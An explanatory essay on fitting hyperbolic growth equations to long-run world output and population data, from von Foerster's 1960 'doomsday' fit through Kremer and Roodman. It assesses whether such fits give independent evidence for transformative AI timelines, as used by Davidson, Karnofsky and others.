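# Do growth models fitted to long-run history give independent evidence about transformative AI?

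## What does it mean to fit a growth model to long-run history?

Output per person in the United States has grown at close to 2% a year for about 150 years. But over the past ten thousand years, growth in total world output has risen from less than 0.03% a year to about 3%. Economists have written simple equations that link how fast an economy grows to how large it already is, and some have fitted them to this longer record. Several of the fitted equations predict that growth will accelerate enormously within decades. This interests some people who forecast the arrival of powerful AI, because the prediction is based on population and output figures and not on any claim about computers.

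### Two records of growth

*Gross world product* (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. It doubles in about 35 years if it grows 2% a year, 23 years at 3%, and under three years at 30%. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) puts GWP in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, by multiplying 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 each, and GWP in 2019 at $74 trillion. GWP therefore doubled between fifteen and sixteen times in twelve thousand years. The doublings took nearly 800 years on average, but the most recent took only nineteen, from 2000 to 2019.

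Growth at a constant percentage rate is *exponential*. Over the long run, growth has been *superexponential*, meaning that the percentage rate has itself risen. Using Roodman's series, Davidson (2021) reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first of those tenfold increases took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses older estimates by the economist Bradford DeLong, finds growth rates spread over five orders of magnitude, too wide a range for any constant rate to fit.

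The shorter record concerns the *frontier*, the country or countries with the most advanced technology and the highest income per person, usually represented by the United States. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind Roodman's essay, reports average US growth per person of 1.7% a year since 1820. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) reports roughly 2% for the past 150 years. If the frontier continues like this while population growth slows and poorer countries finish catching up, world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less, which is how Roodman sums up the conventional expectation. If the longer trend continues instead, as Davidson assumes for the sake of argument, growth passes 30% a year within a few decades.

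The two records are compatible as history because they measure different things. World output grows when population grows, when poor countries catch up and when the frontier advances, and until about 1800 most of its growth came from population. The frontier series measures only the frontier's advance. It is harder to say which record is the better guide to the future. The recent figures are far more reliable, but the older ones cover changes in the growth rate that could not fit within 150 years. Davidson relies mainly on the frontier record for the near future and gives the longer record more weight the further ahead he looks, which is a reasonable judgement but not one based on a calculation.

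### Explosive growth and transformative AI

Davidson uses *explosive growth* to mean GWP growth above 30% a year. He wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know how far off *transformative AI* might be. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI as AI that makes GWP grow at roughly 20 to 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. By this definition, whether an AI system is transformative depends only on its effect on world output, not on its abilities or test scores.

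A forecast of growth is therefore partly a forecast of transformative AI. If world growth stays near 3% until 2100, transformative AI does not arrive before then, however capable AI systems become. Explosive growth would be weaker evidence that transformative AI had arrived, because growth of 30% could have another cause. An equation with no term for AI can at most predict the growth, so the claim that AI would cause it needs a separate argument.

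### The hyperbolic equation

The equation at the centre of the debate has two constants:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the level of output (or of population), s sets the overall pace of growth, and B, the *scale effect*, determines how strongly growth depends on y. Each doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^B.

With B = 0, size makes no difference: the growth rate equals s for ever, and growth is exponential. With B between 0 and 1, a larger economy grows faster, but less than in proportion to its size. At B = 0.5, for example, output has to rise a hundredfold before the growth rate rises tenfold. With B = 1 the growth rate moves in step with output, so that an economy twice the size grows twice as fast. Every value above zero gives *hyperbolic growth*, a kind of superexponential growth with an awkward property: output becomes infinite at a finite date. The solution of the equation,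 with y0 for today's output and t for years from now, makes this visible:

y = (y0^(−B) − s × B × t)^(−1/B)

The bracket shrinks as the years pass. When it reaches zero, output is infinite, and that happens after

y0^(−B) / (s × B) years.

This is the *explosion date*. Since s × y0^B is today's growth rate, the wait until then equals 1 divided by (B times today's growth rate). AI Impacts says that, on the historical pattern, an economy growing at 1% a year is about 200 years from infinity. The formula gives 200 years when B = 0.5.

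In an example closer to the present, today's output is 1, today's growth is 3% and B is 0.5. Then s is 0.03 and the explosion date is 1 / (0.03 × 0.5), or about 67, years away. The table compares this path with constant 3% growth, using continuously compounded rates.

| Years from now | Growth rate, B = 0.5 | Output, B = 0.5 | Output at constant 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.3% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
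| 40 | 7.5% | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 12% | 16 | 4.5 |
| 60 | 30% | 100 | 6.0 |
| 65 | 120% | 1,600 | 7.0 |

For the first twenty years the two paths are hard to tell apart. The growth rate takes 33 years to double, then 17 years to double again, then 8. It reaches 30% after 60 years, when output is 100 times today's, compared with about six times under constant growth. Seven years later, output in the equation becomes infinite. The timing of this explosion depends on the scale effect, B. Starting from the same 3% growth, it comes after 33 years if B = 1 and after 133 years if B = 0.25. In each case growth reaches 30% nine-tenths of the way to the explosion.

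Infinite output is impossible, and nobody in this debate expects it. Roodman interprets the infinity as a sign that the equation fails at some point as output rises, when a limit it leaves out starts to constrain growth. The relevant row for AI forecasting is the one at 60 years, where output is very large but finite.

### Why growth might depend on size

A growth model describes how an economy combines inputs, typically labour, capital (machines and buildings), skills and technology, to produce output. An input is *endogenous* if the model explains its growth, as when part of this year's output pays for next year's machines. It is *exogenous* if the modeller takes its growth from outside the model, for instance from a United Nations population projection.

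Whether a model treats its inputs as exogenous or endogenous largely determines what kind of growth it produces. Robert Solow's model of the 1950s, still a standard starting point, treats labour and technology as exogenous and lets technology improve at a fixed rate, say 1% a year. If the number of workers and the state of technology stay the same, each extra machine adds less output than the last, so the economy settles into a growth rate that the exogenous inputs determine. As Roodman points out, Solow in effect built steady growth into his model.

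Roodman illustrates the alternative with a toy economy that starts with one unit of each input and one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to raise every input to two units. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, since this amounts to adding a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology doubles output again, to four, because everyone can use the same idea at once. Reinvestment also quadruples, so each input rises by four units to six, and output reaches 36. In the next generation each input rises by 36 units to 42, and output reaches 1,764. Output has grown fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold. If technology stays at one unit throughout, output only doubles every generation. In continuous time, the accelerating version is the hyperbolic equation with B = 0.5.

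This gives the equation a basis in theory as well as a fit to the data. But making every input endogenous is also an assumption. Among other things, it requires that more output lead to more people, which stopped being true in the richest countries in the late 19th century. As Davidson notes, a model with more endogenous inputs can explain more but also contains more that can be disputed.

### What the fitting settles and what it leaves open

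Fitting the equation means finding the values of s and B that bring it closest to the historical figures. One method uses growth rates. On logarithmic scales the equation is a straight line, log(growth rate) = log(s) + B × log(y), so the modeller plots each period's growth rate against output at the start of the period and finds the line closest to the points. The line's slope is B. Another method solves the equation first and fits the resulting curve to output at each date. Roodman adds terms for depreciation and random shocks to the growth-rate approach, so his fit gives a range of possible histories and a median explosion date. His main series has only a few dozen observations, and the first two are 5,000 years apart.

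The data affect the estimate of B. The equation doesn't require B to be positive, and fitting it to a history of constant growth would give a value near zero. But the modeller fixes much before estimating B, including the form of the equation. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits world output from 1 to 1973 CE with a simple hyperbola, the curve that B = 1 produces. The curve accounts for 99.6% of the variation in the data but becomes infinite in 1987. The paper's preferred curve for output is a quadratic hyperbola, which corresponds to B = 0.5, and it keeps the simple one for population. Both curves come from the same family, but a modeller can also choose an equation outside it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discusses an equation in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level. Growth still accelerates,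 but the growth rate doubles at regular intervals and output never becomes infinite. If the rate starts at 3% and doubles every 33 years, it reaches 30% after about 110 years, compared with 60 in the hyperbolic example.

The basic equation also uses a single B for the whole of history, so it cannot represent an economy whose growth sped up for millennia and then levelled off. AI Impacts, which takes the long trend seriously, reports that growth over the last half-century has fallen well behind that trend.

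The forecast also depends on the choice of data. Roodman has sensible reasons for his choices. He chose GWP over population because he thinks output is a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. He prefers to start in 10,000 BCE because earlier figures are especially conjectural, and because he doubts that the same process was at work before humans had language. When he starts the record a million years ago instead, his median explosion year is 2060 with annual figures after 1950 and 2041 with figures for every tenth year. When he applies his preferred settings to world population instead of output, the median moves from 2047 to 2175.

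So a fitted explosion date depends on both the historical record and decisions about how to read it. Some forecasters nevertheless treat such dates as evidence for transformative AI that is independent of arguments about AI itself. Should the fits still change a forecast that already accounts for those arguments? Or do the ancient data, the choice of equation and the step from past growth to AI bring back the assumptions that the fits were meant to test?

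## What have the best-known fits found?

Fitting hyperbolic equations to human history began as a warning about overpopulation. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published an article in *Science* that gave Friday, 13 November 2026 as the date when world population would become infinite. Later authors kept the equation but added economic theory, a longer record and better statistics.

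### An infinite population in 2026

Von Foerster and his colleagues began by contrasting people with other animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population levels off. People can communicate and work together against hunger and disease, so a larger human population might grow faster than a smaller one. The three authors expressed this idea as the hyperbolic equation, with y as population, and estimated B from the data.

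"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a curve to about two dozen estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. In the notation used here, the fit gave B = 1.01. It put the explosion in late 2026, give or take five and a half years, and the estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. With B this close to 1, population doubles in about half the time that remains before the explosion. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the formula implied growth of 1.5% a year and a doubling time of about 33 years.

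Staying within 7% of two thousand years of population estimates is a milder test than it sounds. Most of the people alive in one decade are still alive in the next, so a smooth curve with the right level at a few dates will also be close at the dates in between. The formula also fails for the very distant past, since it gives a population of one person 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

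It isn't clear how the authors did this calculation with a slide rule. Roodman thinks they most likely chose the explosion date informally and then fitted the other constants around it. He also takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a sign that they were joking. But their practical proposal, to reduce the average family to slightly more than two children, was serious. The equation had no variables for food, income or inventions, so it described an acceleration without giving an economic reason for it.

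### Why more people might mean faster growth

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied the reason. His simplest model combines an assumption about ideas with an assumption about food.

The assumption about ideas is the one behind Roodman's toy economy: everyone can use the same idea at once, a property that economists call *non-rivalry*. Inventing the plough costs the same whether ten people or ten million go on to use it. Suppose each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful. Twice as many people then make twice as many inventions, and everyone benefits from all of them. Kremer writes this as

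growth rate of technology = g × p

where p is population and g is research productivity per person.

The assumption about food comes from Thomas Malthus. People work a fixed amount of land with technology A, and together they produce

output = A × p^α

with α between 0 and 1. Each extra worker adds less than the last, because the land does not expand, so income per person falls as population rises. Population grows when income is above the level at which births and deaths balance, and shrinks when income is below it. Kremer calls this level ȳ and, in the simplest version, assumes that population adjusts to it immediately. Setting income per person equal to ȳ and solving for population gives

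p = (A / ȳ)^(1 / (1 − α))

Better technology therefore produces more people but not richer ones. Kremer suggests one third as a generous figure for 1 − α, the share of output that goes to land. Population then rises with the cube of technology, so that a 10% improvement supports 33% more people at the same income. In terms of growth rates, population grows 1 / (1 − α) times as fast as technology. Substituting the equation for ideas gives

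growth rate of population = (g / (1 − α)) × p

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1, almost exactly what von Foerster and his colleagues had found by fitting a curve.

The value of 1 follows from the convenient assumption that an inventor adds the same percentage to technology however advanced it already is. Kremer also considers a less favourable case, in which each invention adds a fixed absolute amount, so further percentage gains become harder. B then falls to α, or about two thirds. Growth still accelerates, because the number of inventors grows faster than ideas become harder to find. But if extra output stops leading to extra people, the number of inventors no longer keeps up automatically.

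To test the model, Kremer regressed the world population growth rate in each of 37 periods from one million BCE to 1990 on the population at the start of the period. If technology had advanced independently of population, the slope would be zero. Each extra billion people was associated with an extra 0.52 percentage points of annual growth (standard error 0.03), and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model implies. Population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

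The 92% makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Population grew by less than half a percent a year in every period before 1800, so a few recent decades, with billions of people and growth of 1 to 2%, largely determine the slope. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the share fell to 62%. The slope hardly changed, though, and it stayed clearly positive when he dropped the data from before 200 BCE or used other scholars' population figures. The positive relationship between population and its growth rate is fairly secure, but its exact form is less certain.

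When Kremer estimated the exponent B directly from the data, he got 1.03 (standard error 0.08) using all the periods, and 1.22 (0.11) after leaving out the last two, when population growth had begun to slow. Unweighted versions gave 0.91 and 1.43. He warns that quite different values fit almost equally well, and that readers should treat the estimates with caution.

He also looked for evidence outside the world totals. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas began to cut the land routes between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If larger populations invent more, technology should have advanced faster on the larger landmasses. By 1500 the Old World had nearly five people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.03. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and stone tools with handles, which mainland Australians had, and the Flinders Islanders had died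 out. If technology were unrelated to population, the chance of the five regions ranking in order of size would be 1 in 120.

Kremer's comparison covers only five regions, which differed in more than size. The model also matches the regions' ranking better than their population densities. To reproduce the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer has to assume research productivity more than six times as high as his regression implies, and even then the model gives the Americas only about a sixth of their estimated density. But the comparison tests the proposed cause of the acceleration, which fitting a curve to world population cannot do.

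Kremer did not expect the acceleration to continue. In the full version of his model, population takes time to respond to income. As population grows, technology advances faster, until births can no longer keep up and income starts to rise. Beyond some level of income, families have fewer children and population growth declines. Kremer remarks in a footnote that without this change, his simple hyperbolic equation would produce an infinite population in finite time. Income growth afterwards depends on whether percentage gains in technology keep getting harder. If they do, growth settles at a steady rate that depends on population growth. If they don't, and population keeps rising, income growth increases without limit. Extending the hyperbolic equation into the future therefore leaves out the part of Kremer's theory that explains why population growth slows.

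### Adding chance to history

Kremer's regression treats each period separately, with an equation that predicts average growth and an error term that covers whatever else happened. Roodman objects that accidents have consequences beyond the period in which they occur. Under the hyperbolic equation, a plague that halves output also slows later growth, because a smaller economy grows more slowly. With B = 0.55, halving output makes the wait for the explosion 46% longer, for example about 1,460 years instead of 1,000. An early invention of the wheel brings forward much of what follows. Under exponential growth, the plague would set output back by exactly one doubling time, whenever it struck.

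The uneven spacing of the data makes this problem worse, because a shock early in a long gap has far more time to affect growth than a shock in a short one. A regression with one error term per gap ignores this. Even if it described five-year periods correctly, it would misdescribe ten-year ones. Roodman therefore lets shocks arrive at every moment. In simplified form,

growth rate at each moment = s × y^B + δ + random shock

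where δ is a constant rate of loss or gain that does not depend on the size of the economy. He adapted the mathematics from finance. For any starting level of output, the model gives the probability of each level at a later date, and fitting it means finding the constants that make the recorded series most probable.

Roodman tested his method and Kremer's on artificial histories in which he knew the true value of B. His estimates varied a little over a third as much as those from Kremer's method. But he generated the histories with his own equation, so the test measures his method's precision assuming the equation is right. He also chose a formula for the size of the shocks that keeps the model solvable, and he concedes that this may misstate how random history has been.

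His preferred fit uses 35 figures for GWP between 10,000 BCE and 2019. It gives a scale effect of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the median explosion year is 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and the probability that output never explodes is about 10^−69.

If the equation and its constants are correct, that last number is the chance that future shocks will be bad enough to stop the acceleration. At today's level of output, that would take an almost impossible run of bad luck. The number shouldn't be used as a forecast because it leaves out the chance that the equation is wrong, which is vastly greater than 10^−69. The standard error of eight years covers uncertainty about the constants, but it also leaves out uncertainty about the form of the equation.

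The same fit gives a much less definite date when projected from 10,000 BCE, the start of the record. The median explosion year is then 1527, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years. Roodman plots twenty simulated histories from that starting point. Output explodes by 3000 BCE in one of them and still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE in others. The real series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of such simulations, which he considers a good fit.

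The early median date after 2019 is partly due to a mismatch at the end of the series. With Roodman's fitted constants and 2019's output, the equation gives growth of about 7% a year, about twice the actual average of 3.6% in his data for the 2010s. With the same B but a starting growth rate of 3.6%, the formula for the explosion date gives a wait of about fifty years, until roughly 2070.

### How much the estimates move

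Roodman repeated the exercise with other samples and measures. The table gives his main results, with standard errors in brackets. The last column shows the chance that an economy starting where the series starts would never explode.

| Series | B | Median explosion year, from 2019 | Chance of no explosion, from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, every tenth year after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) | about 1 in 6 billion |
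| GWP from 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) | 15% |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, every tenth year after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) | 61% |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) | 97.8% |
| World population from 10,000 BCE | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 (48) | under 1 in 10 trillion |
| GWP per person from 10,000 BCE | 1.70 (0.34) | 2028 (5) | 16% |
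| French output per person from 10,000 BCE | 0.95 (0.26) | 2065 (43) | 17% |

For GWP, the median explosion year ranges from 2041 to 2073. The treatment of the years since 1950 matters more than the choice of starting date. Annual figures include slumps and recoveries, and Roodman argues that these short-term swings lower the estimate of B. He therefore keeps only every tenth year, plus 2019, which brings the explosion forward by about two decades. His argument is reasonable, and the fits with annual data do worse on his statistical checks, but he calls his preference for the ten-year data mild.

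Errors in the ancient figures matter less if they all run in the same direction. Roodman raised and then lowered the whole series by its estimated uncertainty. That uncertainty is a factor of nearly three for the earliest dates, but the median year moved only to 2043 and 2050. Switching to DeLong's output estimates, with both series ending in 2000, moved the median by nine years. These checks don't test whether the scholars who built the series assumed some of the pattern.

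The population fit has almost the same B as the preferred GWP fit but explodes more than a century later because its current growth rate is lower. At 2019 levels, the population fit gives growth of about 1.2% a year, close to the real figure, while the GWP fit gives 7%. The predicted date therefore depends heavily on whether one thinks population or output drives innovation. Estimates of B for population also differ. Kremer's estimate of 1.03 is nearly twice Roodman's, although both rely heavily on the same historical atlas. For a population growing at 1% a year, Kremer's value puts the explosion about 97 years away and Roodman's about 179.

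The equation does worst on output per person. In simulations from the start of the record, the median path explodes before 6600 BCE, both for the world and for France, which Roodman uses to represent the frontier. Income per person barely changed for thousands of years and then rose steeply within two centuries. In these fits, a curve steep enough to match the recent rise also takes off much too early. Roodman replies that income per person is the wrong kind of quantity for a one-variable model, since an economy reinvests output in people, machines and ideas, not in a ratio. That is a fair defence, but growth in output per person now makes up most of world growth.

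The statistical tests are less decisive than they may appear. Roodman's preferred fit easily beats a model of constant exponential growth, but few people think growth has been constant for twelve thousand years. The test doesn't compare the hyperbolic curve with Robin Hanson's model, for example, in which history is a sequence of exponential phases. The errors in Roodman's fit also come in runs, when they should be independent. When he fits the model only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of the predictions. Output is again unexpectedly high in 1870 and 1913, even after he adds the earlier observations, and it is low in recent decades. He concludes that 19th-century growth broke with the past in a way that his model can't fully accommodate.

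Roodman's preferred fit is also in tension with US data on research. He translates his B into a measure of how the return on research spending changes as technology advances. Zero means a given amount of spending always adds the same amount to technology, and a negative value means it adds less and less. The preferred fit implies 0.20, with a standard error of 0.18, so he sees no clear sign over the whole record that ideas are becoming harder to find. But when he reworks US data for 1930 to 2015 from a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, he gets −3, which means that doubling the level of technology cuts the return on research to an eighth.

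In principle, growth can still accelerate despite a steep decline in research returns. In Roodman's illustrative model with several inputs, the economy stays unstable as long as the measure is above −9, because rising output funds ever more research. That threshold assumes that population also responds to output. However, the single constant that fits twelve thousand years of GWP is a poor summary of research since 1930.

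### A world that should never have taken off

The 97.8% in the table comes from the longest series, with annual data after 1950. It means that an economy starting where humanity did a million years ago would almost certainly never have taken off. Yet from 2019 onwards the same fit makes an explosion virtually certain.

Both results follow from the balance between growth and loss. The fit has a small negative δ, which means a steady loss of productive capacity, and only a large enough economy grows fast enough to offset it. Growth and loss balance at annual output of about $77 million in 1990 dollars. Roodman's series starts below that, at $50 million, and an economy that small can cross the threshold only with a run of good luck. When Roodman simulated 99 histories, one took off within a quarter of a million years and the others never escaped decline.

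Roodman offers two readings of his model's finding that takeoff was improbable. The model may be roughly right, in which case humanity was very lucky. Anyone writing a paper about economic growth would have to be living in a lucky history, so the improbability of takeoff would not count against the model. Or the model may be substantially incomplete, which Roodman says it surely is. It leaves out the Malthusian link between income and population, which would have kept real societies much more stable than the simulated ones. It also applies the same constants before and after the development of language.

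The incomplete model seems the better explanation. The figure is too sensitive to the choice of data to support a claim about human luck. Keeping only every tenth year after 1950 lowers it from 97.8% to 61%, with a standard error of about 50 percentage points. Data from the last seventy years should not change the estimated odds of survival in the Stone Age that much. Starting in 10,000 BCE, as Roodman prefers, avoids the problem, but then his best-fitting equation covers only the part of history in which takeoff had become likely.

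### What infinite output means

Roodman suggests three things missing from the equation that could explain why it breaks down before output becomes infinite. The most technical is delay. The equation treats innovation as a continuous flow that reaches the whole world instantly, but inventions take time to spread. Ignoring that delay is reasonable when growth is 1% a year, but not when it is 1% an hour. Delays would keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. He thinks AI is the most plausible way for output to grow that large, but he bases this on what machines might do, not on the equation.

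The equation also leaves out people's choices and the physical limits on the supply of energy and materials that production uses up. Households and firms save and invest at rates the modeller has fixed in advance, however drastically their circumstances change.

To explore the effect of natural limits, Roodman uses the model with several inputs (technology, capital, population and skills), all endogenous. He starts with a large population and very little of the other inputs. In one run the economy barely changes for a long time and then explodes around 1800, a date he set by choosing the starting point. In another he lowers the starting levels of technology, capital and skills by about a third of a percent, and the economy declines permanently.

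Roodman then adds a stock of natural resources that renews itself by 0.1% a year and shrinks as production uses it up. At first resources accumulate, which brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. But as output surges, the economy uses resources much faster than they can recover, and both the stock and output fall to zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, since people would presumably change course first. Still, the run shows that a model can reproduce a long acceleration without ever reaching infinity. The simplest version's impossible forecasts, a common objection, are therefore not a reason to reject every model with accelerating growth.

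Roodman's main conclusion is that the human economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests. When every input is endogenous, a small disturbance in either direction tends to grow, and steady growth becomes the exception. Such an economy could explode, collapse, or do one after the other.

The historical fit supports only part of this conclusion. The data favour acceleration over constant growth, but they do not show that collapse is likely, let alone as likely as explosion. In the fitted one-variable model, the probability of any outcome other than explosion from 2019 onwards is practically zero. The collapse comes from the larger model, for which Roodman took some constants from other economic studies and chose others for illustration. That model shows that an accelerating economy can destroy itself if resources behave in a certain way. The probability of this depends on facts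 about resources, technology and human behaviour that past GWP figures do not contain.

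## How do these fits enter AI forecasts, and what would make them independent evidence?

AI forecasters have used long-run growth fits to support three claims. The strongest is that the fitted curve gives a date for transformative AI. A more modest claim is that growth of 30% a year is not so unprecedented that it should be dismissed. The third is that AI might restart the *ideas feedback loop*, if that loop drove past acceleration. In this loop, more ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. The same writer often accepts one of these claims and rejects another, so it matters which one a forecast relies on.

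### Reading a date off the curve

Roodman's model gives a probability for each level of output in each future year, so we can use it to estimate when growth will first pass 30%. Davidson reports a median of 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on growth, so this estimate looks like a forecast of transformative AI that requires no knowledge of AI.

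The people who work out such dates tend to advise against relying on them. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, a forum post, converts the projection into dates for transformative AI but opens with a warning not to use them as predictions, on the grounds that forecasts like Cotra's draw on more relevant information. Davidson also declines to take a date from the curve, because the model behind it assumes that more output still leads to more people.

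Explosive growth could have a cause other than AI, so even a correct date for it would not be a date for transformative AI. Davidson mentions artificial wombs and genetic engineering, which could also make population respond to output again.

### Answering the objection that such growth is unprecedented

Cotra's draft report gave transformative AI a probability of about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson thought these probabilities were high for an extraordinary claim, and he looked for strong economic reasons to dismiss them but found none. That removes an objection to Cotra's probabilities, but it doesn't show they are right.

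One objection Davidson considers is that 30% growth is too far outside experience, since even China never sustained growth above 10% during its decades of catching up. He replies that the same reasoning would have failed before, because growth of 0.3%, and later of 3%, was also outside the observed range when the world first reached it.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks growth can't leave its past range, but it is less informative about how fast growth can do so. In Roodman's series, output grew by about 0.5% a year between 1700 and 1820 and by nearly 5% a year between 1950 and 1973. That roughly ninefold rise took about two centuries. Going from 3% to 30% by 2100 would be a similar rise in less than half the time. An argument that each rise should come sooner than the last would again depend on the fitted curve.

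Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, turned this kind of reply into an argument about the burden of proof. He accepts that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but argues that transformative AI within a few decades is a less extraordinary claim than it sounds. He means AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, which he thinks might raise growth to 100% a year or more. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, where Roodman, Davidson and Cotra worked.

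Karnofsky imagines a critic who says that the world doesn't change that fast, and that if AI were about to transform the economy, growth would already be picking up in the richest countries, which it isn't. He finds this reasonable, and it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. But he thinks two centuries of steady growth is too short a record to settle the matter. Growth has mostly accelerated over all of economic history, so the recent steadiness could be a "blip". He presents this as a perspective on the burden of proof, not as his main forecast. He also quotes Roodman's advice to read the projection loosely, as "merely adding plausibility to an upswing in the next century".

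Karnofsky's summary table in *AI Timelines* follows the same division. Its probability estimates include a survey of AI researchers and Cotra's report, which estimates when training an AI model as large as a human brain will become affordable. The table puts long-run growth in a separate category, burden of proof. Karnofsky's own estimates of the probability of transformative AI are more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

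The division is hard to maintain, though. Karnofsky also remarks that the explosive growth Roodman's model projects for 2043 to 2065 is not far from what his own probabilities suggest. The match would confirm those probabilities only if the projected dates were reliable, and Karnofsky gives reasons not to put much weight on them. A reader could still easily take the match as confirmation.

In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky considers what would change if better data showed no steady acceleration. The main alternative is a history of separate growth phases, as in Hanson's model. Karnofsky thinks his conclusions would still look about right, but the arguments for them would be somewhat weaker. Hanson's extrapolation also has growth increasing dramatically within about a century, though Karnofsky acknowledges that he sees no strong reason to expect the phases to follow a regular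 pattern.

This answer is convincing about the burden of proof, because both histories contain enormous increases in growth. Whether those increases came gradually or in steps, someone who claims that growth can never again rise tenfold has to explain why they were the last. But if Karnofsky's conclusions hardly depend on which history is right, then evidence for the hyperbolic curve in particular can't support them much.

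### Restarting the ideas feedback loop

Davidson offers three arguments that advanced AI could produce explosive growth. The one closest to the historical fits starts from the feedback loop that, in his account, drove growth until about 1880. Then the *demographic transition*, the change to smaller families as incomes rose, broke the loop, and growth at the frontier stopped accelerating.

Davidson imagines a company that builds robots able to do any job more cheaply than a person. The economy could then increase its supply of labour by spending part of its output on more robots. Some of the robots would do research, their ideas would raise output, and the higher output would pay for more robots. By default, he expects that growth would then accelerate as it did before 1880.

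His next argument uses no ancient data. It starts from models economists built to explain steady 20th-century growth and changes one assumption, about how well capital can replace labour. At present, an economy that keeps buying laptops eventually runs out of people to use them. If AI could replace both the laptop and its user, that limit would disappear and investment could go on raising output. In many of these models, growth then becomes explosive. This often requires the *elasticity of substitution* between capital and labour, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, to rise above 1. Above that value, enough capital can fully replace any worker.

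These two arguments use different evidence, but both assume that AI will replace workers across a very wide range of tasks, including research. Davidson says the mechanism is similar in each. Anyone who doubts that AI will become a good enough substitute for people therefore has a reason to doubt both arguments.

The third argument, which Davidson calls the *ignorance story*, assumes much less. On this view, we don't understand why growth rose over the centuries or why it has been steady since 1900. We know only that it has risen greatly before, and about 120 years of steady growth is too little to rule out another rise. Ruling it out would mean rejecting every theory that makes it plausible, which is hard to do when we know so little. That is fair, but the same ignorance gives no reason to expect growth to speed up rather than slow down. Davidson considers stagnation plausible too, partly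 because slower population growth should mean slower growth in the number of researchers. The ignorance story makes a forecast less confident, but it doesn't establish how probable explosive growth is.

So only the feedback-loop argument depends on the hyperbolic history. If the ancient figures were worthless, Davidson would lose some support for the claim that the loop once accelerated growth, but his models of recent growth would be unaffected.

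Davidson's estimate of explosive growth by 2100 also depends on a separate forecast of AI. He puts the probability that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time above 30%, and the probability that explosive growth follows if it does above one third, so the overall probability is above 10%. An appendix gives his actual overall estimate as about 30%. For the arrival of AI, he cites a survey of AI practitioners that implies about 30% or 60% by 2080, depending on how the question was worded. He also cites Cotra's estimate of about 70% by that year and about 15% from an earlier report of his own. Citing Davidson's growth forecast as a reason to expect AI sooner therefore counts those estimates twice.

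The blogger Scott Alexander had made a similar argument in a 2019 essay. He plotted how long the world economy took to double at different points in history. The doubling times seemed set to shrink to zero in the early 21st century, but they stopped shrinking around 1960. Alexander therefore treated the predicted date as a forecast that had already failed. He attributed the failure to population growth, which had stopped accelerating at about the same time.

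In Alexander's account, an economy used to turn money into food, food into people and some of those people into inventors. Industry weakened the link between money and inventors, because a tractor does a farmer's work but doesn't invent anything. AI might let money buy researchers again. It wouldn't need to be much smarter than people, as long as more spending on computing kept producing more research. Alexander called parts of the essay very speculative and expected some other bottleneck to appear eventually.

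His argument has an advantage over simple extrapolation because the same theory explains both the acceleration and its end. But he chose the explanation after seeing the slowdown, so the slowdown doesn't count as a successful prediction. The claim that AI can replace the missing researchers comes from his view of AI, and nothing in the population figures supports it.

Davidson says that arguments like this do partly claim that this time is different, since they assume that research on AI will pay off far better than the average research of the past century. They also claim that an old pattern will return, in which the labour force grows when output grows. The growth record can support only this second claim.

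### What recent work takes from long-run growth

Roodman's technical paper appeared on a preprint server in May 2026, but he wrote it in June 2020, so it adds nothing to the evidence Davidson and Karnofsky were already using. Several other recent papers focus more on what automation would do than on extending a historical curve.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues from current rates of growth in research. Total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but the paper estimates that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. This growth barely affects the total while AI contributes little of it. Once AI's contribution rivals the human one, total research effort grows much faster, which the paper estimates would be enough to produce a century of technological progress in under ten years.

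None of these figures comes from ancient population estimates, so this argument would still hold if the hyperbolic fits failed. But it shares one important assumption with the feedback loop, that much more research effort brings much faster progress. Kremer's history might offer some support for that assumption, but it can't show that AI labour will keep growing at its present rate or that AI can replace human researchers.

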